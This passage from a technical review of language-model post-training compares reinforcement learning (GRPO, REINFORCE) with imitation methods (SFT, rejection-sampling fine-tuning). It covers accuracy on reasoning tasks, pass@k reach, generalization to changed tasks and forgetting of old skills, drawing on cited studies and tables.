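Such estimates can also mislead, because if a model often gets the right answer after a spurious step, the step appears useful and training makes it more common. Setlur and colleagues studied a related risk in a small task: finding the path from the centre of a star-shaped graph to the end of one arm. Only the first move is difficult, because the model can copy the rest from the description of the graph. Per-step training helped when the model had received little SFT or when SFT had been stopped at the right time. It didn't help after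 too much SFT, because the model had memorised its training paths and every step already had a high estimated value.

### Chaudhry's controlled comparison

Per-step DPO differs from RFT in its loss, data and number of samples, so Setlur and colleagues' results don't show whether GRPO would beat well-tuned RFT. Chaudhry tested this in October 2026 with Qwen3-4B-Base, which had only been pretrained. Each problem consists of a range of whole numbers and a series of operations to apply to them. In one problem, the model must take the numbers from 3 to 51 that are even and divisible by 8, square them, reverse the digits of the squares and find the lower median, which is 652.

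The experiment had six arms, one for each combination of the two methods and three prompt sets. The easy set held 100 problems that the starting model solved in at least six of eight attempts. The mixed set held 100 problems of varied difficulty. The curated set held the 73 mixed-set problems that the model solved in one to seven of eight attempts, which are the problems on which GRPO would initially get an update. Chaudhry registered the main predictions before training and ran each arm three times.

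The table gives average accuracy on 300 new problems, with the model always choosing its most probable token. The starting model scored 67.3%.

| Training prompts | RFT (%) | GRPO (%) | GRPO's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65.9 | 74.3 | 8.4 |
| Mixed | 69.6 | 78.8 | 9.2 |
| Curated | 66.9 | 77.8 | 10.9 |
| Curated, three rounds of RFT | 70.1 | 77.8 | 7.7 |

GRPO and RFT had the same number of rollouts on the easy and mixed sets. GRPO had more on the curated set, but its lead there was only slightly larger than on the other two, so the extra rollouts probably explain little of it.

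Most of GRPO's improvement on the mixed and curated sets came from hard problems. The starting model solved 29% of these, the RFT models 23–30% and the GRPO models 41–58%. On easy problems, every trained model scored between 92% and 97%. Even GRPO models trained only on easy problems got better at hard ones.

RFT barely changed the model's accuracy in this test, so the gap between GRPO and RFT is about as large as GRPO's improvement over the starting model. RFT did help when the model sampled its answers at random, raising accuracy from 42.5% to 51–54%, but GRPO reached 70–77%.

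RFT did 2.7 points worse with the curated prompts than with the mixed set. A difference that small could come from running the test on another machine, so it doesn't show that curation hurts, but curation clearly didn't produce the gain Chaudhry had predicted. Chaudhry expected it to let RFT recover most of GRPO's advantage, on the theory that GRPO wins by ignoring problems that are too easy or too hard.

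Sampling from the current model helped more. Three rounds of RFT closed about 30% of the 10.9-point gap, and about the same share of the 25.1-point gap on randomly sampled answers.

### Controls and limits

Two control runs of GRPO replaced the normal reward. Accuracy fell to 47.7% with random rewards and was 63.7% with a formatting reward, given for stating a final answer, right or wrong. The matching run with the normal reward reached 78.7%, so GRPO's improvement depended on checking whether answers were correct. However, the formatting reward raised accuracy on randomly sampled answers to 60.3%, higher than RFT reached after one round. RFT's gain on that measure may therefore reflect better formatting more than better reasoning.

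The token limit also affected the scores, because an answer that reached it counted as wrong. Even if every RFT answer cut off by the limit had been right and every such GRPO answer wrong, GRPO would still lead by 6.0 to 7.8 points. On a separate test with larger ranges and more operations, however, the limit cut off 20–55% of GRPO's answers, and Chaudhry draws no conclusion from those scores.

Chaudhry tested one model on one artificial task and trained only a small set of added weights. The RFT baseline could also have been stronger. Limiting the number of solutions per problem would have given hard problems more weight and might have narrowed the gap with GRPO, whose advantage was largest on those problems. Chaudhry added the comparisons on the easy and mixed sets after seeing the main test results.

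### Studies that found almost no gap

Xiong and colleagues found refined iterated RFT only 0.2 points behind GRPO on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. On a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, refined RFT averaged 27.6% and GRPO 28.4%. The refinements correct for samples from a slightly older model. Without them, RFT averaged 52.3% on Qwen and 25.9% on Llama. Reinforcement learning methods usually include these corrections, so when they are compared with plain RFT, a gain that imitation could also get from the corrections can be wrongly attributed to rewards. PPO, which trains a value model, did worse than refined RFT on both models.

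Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues argue in *RL in Name Only?* (2025) that GRPO is close to supervised learning. Adding a given token to a text always produces the same next state, and GRPO spreads one final reward equally over all tokens, so a complete answer works like a single action. This leaves the contrast between right and wrong answers in Bay and Yearick's formula.

To test this, Samineni and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on fresh samples, giving right and wrong answers equal weights. They used GSM8K and Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with model sizes in billions of parameters:

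| Training | GSM8K, 0.5 | GSM8K, 1.5 | Countdown, 0.5 | Countdown, 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 55.9 | 78.2 | 37.7 | 71.4 |
| Right and wrong answers | 55.7 | 76.4 | 37.9 | 65.9 |
| Right answers only | 51.7 | 75.0 | 44.0 | 53.6 |
| Wrong answers only | 55.3 | 76.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The version that came closest to GRPO overall also learned from wrong answers, by giving them negative weights. Samineni and colleagues call it filtered supervised fine-tuning, although imitation has no negative weights. Their result shows that GRPO's particular weights matter little, but it doesn't show that imitating successes is enough. Training only on right answers, which is imitation in the usual sense, came within 5 points of GRPO on GSM8K. On Countdown, it scored 6 points above GRPO with the smaller model and 18 points below with the larger one.

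The three studies differ in several ways that could explain their results:

| | Chaudhry | Xiong and colleagues | Samineni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of RFT's samples | Starting model, or three rounds | Current model, every iteration | Current model, throughout |
| Training problems | 73–100 | About 860,000 | About 7,500–8,000 |
| GRPO's lead over right answers only | 7.7 to 10.9 points | 0.2 to 0.8 points | −6.3 to 17.9 points |

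The choice of measure doesn't explain the disagreement. Xiong and colleagues averaged over randomly sampled answers, and on that measure Chaudhry's gap between GRPO and one-round RFT is larger, at 17 to 25 points.

Fresh samples are a more likely explanation, because one-round RFT can't train on solutions the model first finds during training. Chaudhry's RFT also trained on the same solutions four to eight times. Xiong and colleagues used 1,024 problems per iteration, so they would have needed about 840 iterations to go through their pool once.

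But fresh samples can't be the whole explanation either, because both methods used them on Countdown and there was still an 18-point gap. How much wrong answers help seems to depend on the task and the model.

### What wrong answers add

In the experiments by Xiong and colleagues, learning from right answers alone was faster than GRPO for about the first 100 iterations, but then it slowed and GRPO overtook it. As it slowed, the model's answers became less varied and it found fewer new solutions. A looser limit on how far probabilities could rise kept the answers more varied and improved the later results. Training on wrong answers as well may therefore help partly by stopping the model from settling too early on the solutions it has found.

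In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen models by either rewarding only right answers or penalizing only wrong ones, using answers sampled from the current model. Rewarding right answers improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's first attempt, but the model did worse than its untrained version when both had more than eight attempts. When only wrong answers were penalized, the model improved at almost every number of attempts up to 256 and often matched GRPO.

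A model can improve without copying a single right answer. Suppose, for example, that it has counted 33 multiples of 3 and is choosing its next move, which we can treat as one token. Subtracting twenty is wrong, but subtracting six or listing the multiples of 15 would work. If the model chooses a move with probability p and the answer is right, training raises that move's score in proportion to p(1 − p) and lowers every other move's score in proportion to p times the other move's probability. If the answer is wrong, the signs reverse.

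| Next move | Probability | After subtracting six and succeeding | After subtracting twenty and failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract six | 0.30 | +0.210 | +0.150 |
| List the multiples of 15 | 0.15 | −0.045 | +0.075 |
| Subtract twenty | 0.50 | −0.150 | −0.250 |
| Something irrelevant | 0.05 | −0.015 | +0.025 |

When a model can choose between two good moves and a bad one, rewarding one good move makes the other less likely. Penalizing the bad move makes both good moves more likely, and the one that was already more probable gains the most. This preserves variety, but it requires the model to assign some probability to good alternatives beforehand.

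That condition may explain why training on only wrong answers failed on Countdown, where both models finished at 0%. Samineni and colleagues suggest that models need right answers to guide them on harder tasks. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) similarly found that right answers strengthen correct reasoning, wrong answers encourage exploration, and training needs both.

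REINFORCE with rewards of +1 and −1 can do harm when all four answers to a problem are wrong, because it pushes the model away from all four and gives it nothing to copy. When Xiong and colleagues removed such problems, performance improved sharply. GRPO ignores them automatically, which they believe explains most of its advantage over plain REINFORCE. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards made little difference. When they also removed problems whose answers were all right, this simpler method matched GRPO, with averages of 56.4% on Qwen and 28.5% on Llama.

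*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports that updating a model only on problems it failed in all eight rollouts raised pass@256 (success within 256 attempts). This seems to contradict the previous result, but the two studies measured different things. Pushing a model away from its usual mistakes can help it find a rare solution without improving its typical answer.

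The quality of the wrong answers also matters. The per-step method improved results by finding where a solution failed. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) instead trains a model to produce convincing wrong solutions and uses them as the rejected answer in each preference pair.

### Reliability and reach

A model can become more accurate without becoming able to solve any new problems. Suppose it solves each of two problems 5% of the time. After training, it solves one 90% of the time and the other 0.1%. Its average accuracy on a single attempt has risen from 5% to 45%. With 64 attempts per problem, however, the original model solves an average of 96% of the problems and the trained model only 53%, because it now rarely solves the second one.

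Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that models trained by reinforcement learning did better with one attempt per problem, but the models they started from usually caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. This happened in mathematics, programming and problems with images. On Minerva, a set of science and maths problems, a 32-billion-parameter starting model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. Six reinforcement learning algorithms, including PPO, gave similar results.

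A model given many attempts can reach a correct answer by guessing, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model had solved. The starting model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25, so lucky guesses can't explain much of the result. In the same study, distillation from a stronger model improved results at every number of attempts. This suggests that imitation can expand the range of problems a model can solve when the teacher model has knowledge the student lacks.

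ProRL's developers, who used an unusually long course of reinforcement learning, replied that the narrowing occurs mainly where the starting model is already well trained, and that reinforcement learning can add abilities elsewhere. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Invisible Leash* with up to 16,384 attempts per question. The second version of ProRL's 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 48 questions that its starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. Of the 48 gains, 39 were outside mathematics, which partly supports the developers' claim.

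Some of these changes are due to chance, because a model that solves a question once in 8,192 attempts on average will still fail all 8,192 about 37% of the time. But chance should produce roughly as many gains as losses, so it can't easily explain a split of 48 to 175.

Reinforcement learning can bring a very large practical gain even when it doesn't enable the model to solve new problems. On a difficult graph-colouring task, ProRL's model solved 96% of questions on its first attempt, compared with 12% for the starting model, though both solved every question within 2,048 attempts. The trained model is much more useful to someone who wants one answer, because extra attempts help only if there is a way to pick out the correct one.

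Chaudhry's results are consistent with this. With 64 attempts at each of 100 problems, the starting model solved 98.0%, the GRPO models 95.7–96.7% and the one-round RFT models 94.0–96.3%. The differences are too small to show that training made any problems unsolvable for the models, but there is also no sign that it let them solve new ones. GRPO's lead of 8 to 11 points therefore came from solving problems more reliably. RFT changed the model less than GRPO did, but was no better at preserving the range of problems it could solve.

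Other studies have found similar results:

- *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a model got right only after training. The original model solved all of them within 64 attempts.
- In *What Broke & Why*, the software agent's accuracy on one attempt rose by 2.1 points, but its pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%.

Reinforcement learning sometimes enables a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before. *Understanding Diversity Collapse* tracked problems that the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts, and some became solvable during training. Total pass@256 didn't show these gains, because the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of other problems.

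Researchers disagree about when reinforcement learning widens the range of problems a model can solve. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) describes an early phase that can narrow this range and a later one that can widen it. By contrast, *Ring-Zero* (2026), which trained a trillion-parameter model, found that pass@1024 (the share of problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts) rose early and then levelled off, while accuracy on one attempt kept improving. Ring-Zero began reinforcement learning without any SFT, so its early gains may have come from abilities the model already had from pretraining but was not using.

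A little imitation can help reinforcement learning expand the range of problems a model can solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) looks for problems at the edge of a model's ability and adds a small amount of guidance from a teacher. Once the model succeeds occasionally, its rollouts receive different rewards, which gives reinforcement learning a signal to train on. This raised pass@256 more consistently than reinforcement learning alone.

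*Select and Improve* (2026) shows why demonstrations can matter. Some models learned to solve problems only by reasoning forwards, some only by reasoning backwards, and others by either method. During reinforcement learning on longer problems, the forward-only models levelled off at about 60% and the backward-only models at about 50%. The models that had learned both methods did better because they could learn which one suited each type of problem.

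Wu and colleagues also compared imitation and reinforcement learning using the same starting model and maths problems. SFT trained the model to copy worked solutions, while DAPO, a variant of GRPO, trained it with rewards. On Minerva, the DAPO model solved 40.8% of problems on the first attempt, compared with 36.0% for the SFT model. With 256 attempts per problem, the DAPO model solved 55.2% and the SFT model solved 66.9%.

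## Performance on changed tasks and loss of old skills

Researchers test separately whether a model can apply a new skill to changed tasks and whether it has kept its old skills. To test the new skill, they change the task after training. For example, a model that has learned to sell mattresses under one returns policy may fail when the policy changes. To test old skills, they use unrelated tasks that the model could already do, such as arithmetic, since it may have become worse at these while learning to sell.

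### A card game and a walk through New York

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, trained a Llama model with 11 billion parameters on two tasks. In a card game, the model combines the values of four cards to make 24, using each card once. In a navigation task, it follows written directions through city streets, choosing one move at a time. Each task has a text version and a version with images.

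Chu and colleagues stated the rules in every prompt and changed them for the test. In the card task, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In navigation, the model learned with compass directions such as "northeast" and then had to use relative ones such as "slightly left". Other tests kept the rules and changed the images, from black suits to red or from New York to other cities.

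Both methods started from the same model, which already had some SFT, and used equal amounts of computation. The reinforcement learning method was PPO with an outcome reward, and the model could revise its answer after feedback from the verifier. The table gives scores in per cent on the changed tasks:

| Change at test time | Shared starting model | After more SFT | After reinforcement learning |
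|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card values, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Directions, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Directions, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Colour of the cards | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| City | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

Reinforcement learning raised every score, while further SFT lowered them all. But with new card values, reinforcement learning added only 3 to 3.5 points, and the model still lost about 85% of games. Most of the gap between the two methods on that task comes from the drop caused by SFT. The scores for changed directions measure accuracy on single steps, so they understate the effect on whole routes. If a route took ten independent steps, a model with 80.8% accuracy per step would complete about 12% of routes, and one with 91.8% would complete about 43%.

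Reinforcement learning also helped more when the model could retry after feedback. In the text card game with new values, it added 0.48 points when the model had one attempt at each problem and 5.99 points when it had ten, for the same training computation. Part of what carried over may therefore be skill at correcting an answer.

Reinforcement learning still needed SFT first. Without it, every run on the card game failed because the model wrote long, rambling replies and the verifier couldn't extract an answer to reward. Too much SFT was also harmful. When Chu and colleagues started reinforcement learning from a heavily fine-tuned model, the model kept applying the training rule and never recovered its performance on the new rule.

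### The frozen-prompt shortcut

Choosing at random among a handful of directions would get far more than 1.3% of steps right, so the SFT model's errors must have been systematic. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause using the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Their models learned the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right", which the test prompts renamed, for example as the numbers 1 to 4. After SFT on bare answers, Qwen2.5-7B solved 98% of the standard puzzles and none of the renamed ones.

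In the training data, the positions of the boxes changed but the instructions never did. Correct answers always used the same four words, so the model could reach a low loss without using the instructions. Lin and colleagues checked this with a "fake" test, in which the prompt gave new names but the scoring program accepted only the old ones. A model that followed the prompt would score zero. The SFT model scored 93%, so it could still solve the puzzles but was answering with the old names.

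To remove the shortcut, they replaced the four commands in each training example with random words and listed the meanings in the prompt. For the card game, they varied the values of the face cards. They also tried demonstrations with written reasoning. The table shows success rates in per cent for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Training | Sokoban, standard | Sokoban, commands renamed with random symbols | Sokoban, larger grid and two boxes | Cards, standard | Cards, face cards worth 5 | Cards, values of 14–19 |
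|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, bare answers | 98 | 0 | 19 | 61 | 23 | 2 |
| SFT, bare answers, varied prompts | 91 | 84 | 9 | 78 | 71 | 3 |
| SFT, written reasoning | 100 | 22 | 28 | 95 | 90 | 80 |
| SFT, written reasoning, varied prompts | 100 | 100 | 40 | 96 | 93 | 84 |
| GRPO after brief SFT | 90 | 55 | 10 | 93 | 80 | 69 |

Varied prompts made the model follow new instructions but didn't help with harder problems. Written reasoning helped with those, and SFT with both varied prompts and written reasoning beat GRPO in every reported comparison. A Llama model showed a similar pattern, except when the card game used five cards, where GRPO solved 37% of games and SFT solved 23%.

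The comparison favours imitation in two ways. The written reasoning came from another model, Qwen3-8B, which Lin and colleagues had already trained by reinforcement learning on each task. In Sokoban, GRPO gave full reward only for the move that a search program had chosen, so an equally good alternative counted as a mistake. The experiment shows that SFT's collapse under new instructions came from the data, but it doesn't show how well reinforcement learning could do with a better reward.

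### Training length, data and model strength

The tests described so far changed the rules or difficulty of one task. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (April 2026), Ren, Wang and colleagues asked whether SFT on mathematics alone could improve coding, science and instruction following. They trained models on about 20,000 problems with long worked solutions written by Qwen3-32B, a larger model.

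After one pass through the data, Qwen3-14B-Base had improved greatly at mathematics, but its other scores had risen only a little or had fallen. This matched earlier reports that SFT doesn't transfer. Over eight passes, however, several of the other scores first dropped and then rose above their starting level. Researchers who stopped after one pass could therefore mistake unfinished training for a limit of SFT. Early in training, the model wrote very long answers in which it kept exploring unproductive paths. Later answers were shorter, and the correct ones contained more checking.

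Repetition was part of the reason. With the same batch size and 640 updates, eight passes over 2,500 examples led to a score of 59.9% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, compared with 46.8% for one pass over 20,000 examples. Clear overfitting appeared only when Ren and colleagues doubled the learning rate, kept it constant and trained for 16 passes.

They then varied the demonstrations while keeping the eight passes. Scores are again in per cent:

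| Training data for Qwen3-14B-Base | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | LiveCodeBench (coding) | GPQA-Diamond (science) | IFEval (instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| Long reasoning and solution | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| Same solutions, long reasoning removed | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
| Human solutions of mixed quality | 14.0 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |
| Long reasoning on Countdown only | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |

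Training on demonstrations of Countdown, the arithmetic puzzle, improved the model's performance in coding and science, even though the puzzle requires almost no mathematical knowledge. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model learned a general procedure of trying an approach, checking it and going back if it fails. The human solutions covered the same problems as the long solutions, but many skipped steps, and training on the human solutions made the model much worse at coding.

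Model strength also mattered. With the same data and training, the 14-billion-parameter model improved across domains, while a 1.7-billion-parameter version gained little or got worse on every test. The smaller model's answers stayed long, as if it had copied only the appearance of careful reasoning.

Ren and colleagues also ran GRPO with the same starting model, problems and number of updates as SFT. SFT did better on all five reasoning tests, and the results for general abilities were mixed. The two runs didn't use equal computation, and only the SFT run used solutions from a larger model.

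### Giving imitation as much data as reinforcement learning

SFT usually trains on one solution per problem, whereas GRPO samples several. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked how much of the gap this difference explains. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 17,391 mathematics problems from the DAPO dataset and tested it on twelve sets of general reasoning questions on subjects such as science, planning and everyday physics. GRPO with eight rollouts per problem raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8 on general reasoning and from 42.7 to 50.9 on mathematics.

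The solutions for SFT came from two models, the stronger Qwen3-14B and the Qwen2.5-7B model that GRPO had just trained. With one correct solution per problem, both sets brought mathematics scores to about GRPO's level, but general reasoning reached only 34.9 with Qwen3-14B's solutions and 38.7 with the GRPO model's. A mixture with 70% of its solutions from the GRPO model reached 40.1.

They then changed the amount of data in three steps:

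- About 10,000 examples gave SFT one correct solution for each problem that the model had solved at least once during GRPO. General reasoning was better than with the previous, larger set, and mathematics was about the same. Solutions to problems beyond the model's reach may have done harm.
- About 39,000 examples matched the number of correct rollouts that GRPO had produced for each problem. SFT then came close to GRPO on general reasoning.
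- About 138,000 examples matched the total number of rollouts, by adding roughly 98,000 wrong solutions. With the GRPO model as the source, SFT reached 43.7, level with GRPO's 43.8.

At the largest size, a mixture with 90% from the GRPO model and 10% from Qwen3-14B scored 44.4, which is 0.6 points higher than reinforcement learning alone. Each score has a standard error of about 0.4 from the choice of test questions, so the gap is about one standard error of the difference. Hou and colleagues also trained each model only once. On a second model, Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture scored 42.6 and GRPO scored 42.5. It is safer to treat both results as ties.

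Copying wrong solutions helped, which is surprising because GRPO pushes the model away from them. When Hou and colleagues had two larger models grade samples of these solutions, 82% to 91% had correct or mostly correct intermediate steps. A wrong solution can be sound until a late mistake, so a model that imitates it learns mostly good steps. Replacing about 10,000 wrong solutions with new correct ones barely changed the score, which was 43.4 instead of 43.7.

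Extra computation doesn't explain the gain. Three passes over the 39,000 correct solutions took nearly as much training as one pass over all 138,000 examples but gave worse general reasoning. This seems to contradict Ren and colleagues, who found that repeating examples worked better than adding variety. But their demonstrations were long texts from a much larger model, which a student model may need several passes to learn. Most of Hou and colleagues' best data came from a model closely related to the student, so one pass may have been enough. Ren and colleagues also got their best results by repeating the larger set.

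### Rare methods and missing answers

Hou and colleagues think that larger sets help because they contain more rare ways of solving problems. They had a language model label the method in each solution and got a list of 138 methods, from parity arguments to generating functions. The GRPO model's data covered 101 of them with one solution per problem and 132 with eight. When the training data left out rare methods, the trained model used such methods in 40 correct answers on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 108 before. Removing rare methods from the data therefore changes how a model reasons, but the counts are small for a test with thousands of questions.

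They also proved a version of this claim for a very small network. Each training question can be solved by K methods, each with its own clue in the text, while each test question contains only one of the clues. A network trained by imitation is almost always right if that clue's method made up at least 1/log K of the demonstrations, but right at most half the time if it made up 1/K or less. For K = 100, these thresholds are about 22% and 1%. Reinforcement learning learns all the methods equally because the reward treats them alike. However, the proof uses the exact expected reward, so the network never has to find a rare method by sampling. Yue and colleagues found that, in practice, reinforcement learning can narrow the range of problems a model solves.

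Some of GRPO's improvement in "general reasoning" may be better answer formatting, which also affected Chaudhry's results. Three of the twelve tests account for about 80% of the gain. One of them is MMLU-Pro, where the score rose from 9.2 to 45.7. Its questions have up to ten options, so guessing would score about 10. The model trained on one Qwen3-14B solution per problem scored 1.1. Scores below chance suggest that the grading program often found no answer in the expected form.

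### Separating the objective from the search for data

The best SFT data in this study came mostly from a model that GRPO had already trained. When the same number of examples, 138,000, came only from Qwen3-14B, a stronger model, SFT reached 36.7, about 7 points below GRPO.

Reinforcement learning both searches for solutions that suit the model and updates the model using rewards. Hou and colleagues show that the ordinary imitation loss can replace the reward-based update once the right solutions exist. They don't show that imitation could have found those solutions, and a developer who followed their recipe would have to run reinforcement learning first. Lin and colleagues' demonstrations came from a similar source. The slogan that SFT memorises is therefore wrong about the loss, but it describes fairly well what happens with narrow data from a convenient source.

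### How much a model forgets

A model can do well on changed versions of a new task while losing skills it had before. For example, Ren and colleagues found that all three models they checked complied with more harmful requests after SFT on long mathematical reasoning. For Qwen3-14B-Base, the share of responses containing a justification for helping, such as an educational purpose, rose from 6.3% before training to 67.3% after. It was 31.0% when the long reasoning was removed from the demonstrations.

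In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) measured forgetting more broadly. They trained Llama and Qwen models on instruction following, general knowledge or Countdown, then tested them on the other two tasks, as well as on competition mathematics and two safety tests. SFT used correct responses from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Each cell in the table gives the gain on the new task, followed by the average loss on the others, in percentage points. A negative loss is an improvement.

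| Model and new task | SFT | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instructions | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, knowledge | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instructions | 24.2 / 5.6 | 5.7 / 2.9 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, knowledge | 9.4 / 14.6 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 / 29.2 | 11.9 / −0.1 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

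SFT improved the most at following instructions, but it always forgot more than either reinforcement learning method. Learning more doesn't fully explain its larger losses, because on Countdown with Qwen, SFT and REINFORCE gained about the same amount, and only SFT lost 29 points on other tasks. A lower learning rate reduced SFT's forgetting, but the model learned less of the new task, even with more passes over the data.

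To guard against poor tuning as an alternative explanation, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs between new and old skills that each method could reach. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, and a larger model on a robot task. Old skills stayed almost unchanged as the new one improved with GRPO, but they declined with SFT, most sharply when the new task was mathematics, where even a small gain came with a large loss of old skills.

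### Distance from the starting model

Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting whichever method is used. The best one they found was the divergence between the starting model π₀ and the trained model π:

D(π₀, π) = Σ π₀(y | x) log[ π₀(y | x) / π(y | x) ], averaged over prompts x from the new task.

This measure is zero if training leaves the model's responses to new-task prompts unchanged, and it grows as the trained model gives less probability to the starting model's responses. A developer can compute it without knowing which old skills are at risk, because it requires only those prompts.

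Shenfeld and colleagues tested this on a small network that had learned to recognise both clothes and handwritten digits. The new task was to label a digit as even or odd by naming any digit of the right kind, so "8" was also a correct answer for a picture of a 4, and many different policies could be perfect. When they plotted how much the network forgot about clothes against divergence, SFT and reinforcement learning fell on the same curve, which explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. Measures of how far the weights had moved explained 34% to 58%. For language models, divergence explained 71%.

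Reinforcement learning tends to find a nearby solution because it starts from what the model already does. In the counting problem, suppose again that the model's next move is to subtract six with probability 0.30 or list the multiples of 15 with probability 0.15, and that everything else fails. Its success rate P is 0.45. Filtering out the failures leaves a policy f that subtracts six two-thirds of the time and lists multiples one-third of the time. For any policy q that always succeeds,

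D(q, π₀) = D(q, f) + log(1/P).

The last term is the same for every such policy, and D(q, f) is zero only when q equals f, so the filtered policy, f, is the closest perfect policy, at a distance of log(1/0.45), or 0.80. Demonstrations that always list the multiples of 15 are just as correct, but copying them takes the model to a distance of log(1/0.15), or 1.90.

Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, under some technical conditions, a policy gradient with right-or-wrong rewards converges to the perfect policy closest to the starting model, among those the model can represent. The theorem uses divergence in the opposite direction from their best predictor of forgetting, but the two directions predicted forgetting almost equally well in the digit task.

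If forgetting depends on distance from the starting network, imitating a policy close to that network should also cause little forgetting. For the digit task, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the perfectly accurate labels closest to the starting network. SFT on these labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. In another test, SFT on the outputs of a network trained by reinforcement learning matched that network's balance of learning and forgetting. As in Hou and colleagues' experiments, the imitation loss performed well once it had suitable data.

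### On-policy data as the cause

GRPO differs from SFT in several ways at once, so Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry questions:

| Source of responses | Learns only from right answers | Also learns from wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Current model | REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 | GRPO |
| Fixed data from elsewhere | SFT | SimPO, a method that compares right and wrong answers |

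REINFORCE behaved like GRPO, and SimPO behaved like SFT. The source of the responses therefore determined how much the model forgot, while learning from wrong answers made little difference. REINFORCE with these rewards amounts to imitating the current model's correct answers, so this form of imitation also protects old skills.

Chen and colleagues reached the same conclusion by removing parts of GRPO. Removing the penalty for moving away from the starting model left forgetting about the same, except when Llama learned to follow instructions. REINFORCE, which lacks GRPO's advantage estimate, usually learned less but forgot almost as little. The advantage estimate seems to help the model learn the new skill, while on-policy data seem to preserve its old ones.

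This conflicts with the common intuition that SFT should forget less than reinforcement learning. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains, SFT draws its samples from the target behaviour and reinforcement learning draws them from the model. SFT should therefore spread the model's probability over everything in the target, while reinforcement learning should concentrate it on one part and might abandon the rest. Chen and colleagues simulated this with bell curves, one for an old skill and one for a new skill. When the model was a single curve, SFT did forget slightly less. When the model had two curves, one already covering the old skill, reinforcement learning moved the other curve to the new skill and left the first in place. SFT stretched the other curve and took probability from the old skill. A pretrained language model has many behaviours, so it probably resembles the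 model with two curves.

All these experiments still used a reward, because a verifier chose which answers the model learned from. They show that negative weights and penalties aren't needed to prevent forgetting, but they don't test on-policy data without a verifier. On-policy distillation, which needs no task reward, would be one way to test this.

The training data also seem to need refreshing. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, one-round RFT on the starting model's solutions still caused a great deal of forgetting. SFT on new solutions that the model wrote at the start of each pass was at least as accurate as SFT on the 70-billion-parameter model's responses, and it caused little or no forgetting. Sampling once per pass takes much less compute than sampling after every update. Resampling also helped with the new task in Chaudhry's experiment, though less than GRPO did.

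The failure of one-round RFT is hard to reconcile with the theory that forgetting depends on distance from the starting model, because the starting model's correct samples come from the closest policy to it that gives only correct answers. The failure may occur because a model trained repeatedly on a few samples memorises them and moves well past the policy that produced them. Chen and colleagues also report that divergence and forgetting weren't always linked in their experiments. The evidence that on-policy data helps is therefore stronger than the evidence that divergence explains why.

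## Whether language models can learn usable value estimates

The guarantees for value estimates assume that a learner can estimate Q and V fairly accurately, which has proved hard with language models. Hong, Dragan and Levine (2024), in *Q-SFT*, note that earlier value-based methods often lost to plain imitation on language tasks. *DeepSeekMath* introduced GRPO, which has no value model, and the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes methods of this kind as the default for language models. Several groups have still tried to learn better estimates.

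### The Bellman update on text

The usual way to learn values from recorded attempts is the Bellman update, which trains the value of an action on the estimated value of whatever comes next:

target for Q(s, a) = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′).

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the possible next actions a′. γ is 1 or slightly less, and a value below 1 gives later rewards a little less weight. Bootstrapping means learning one estimate from another.

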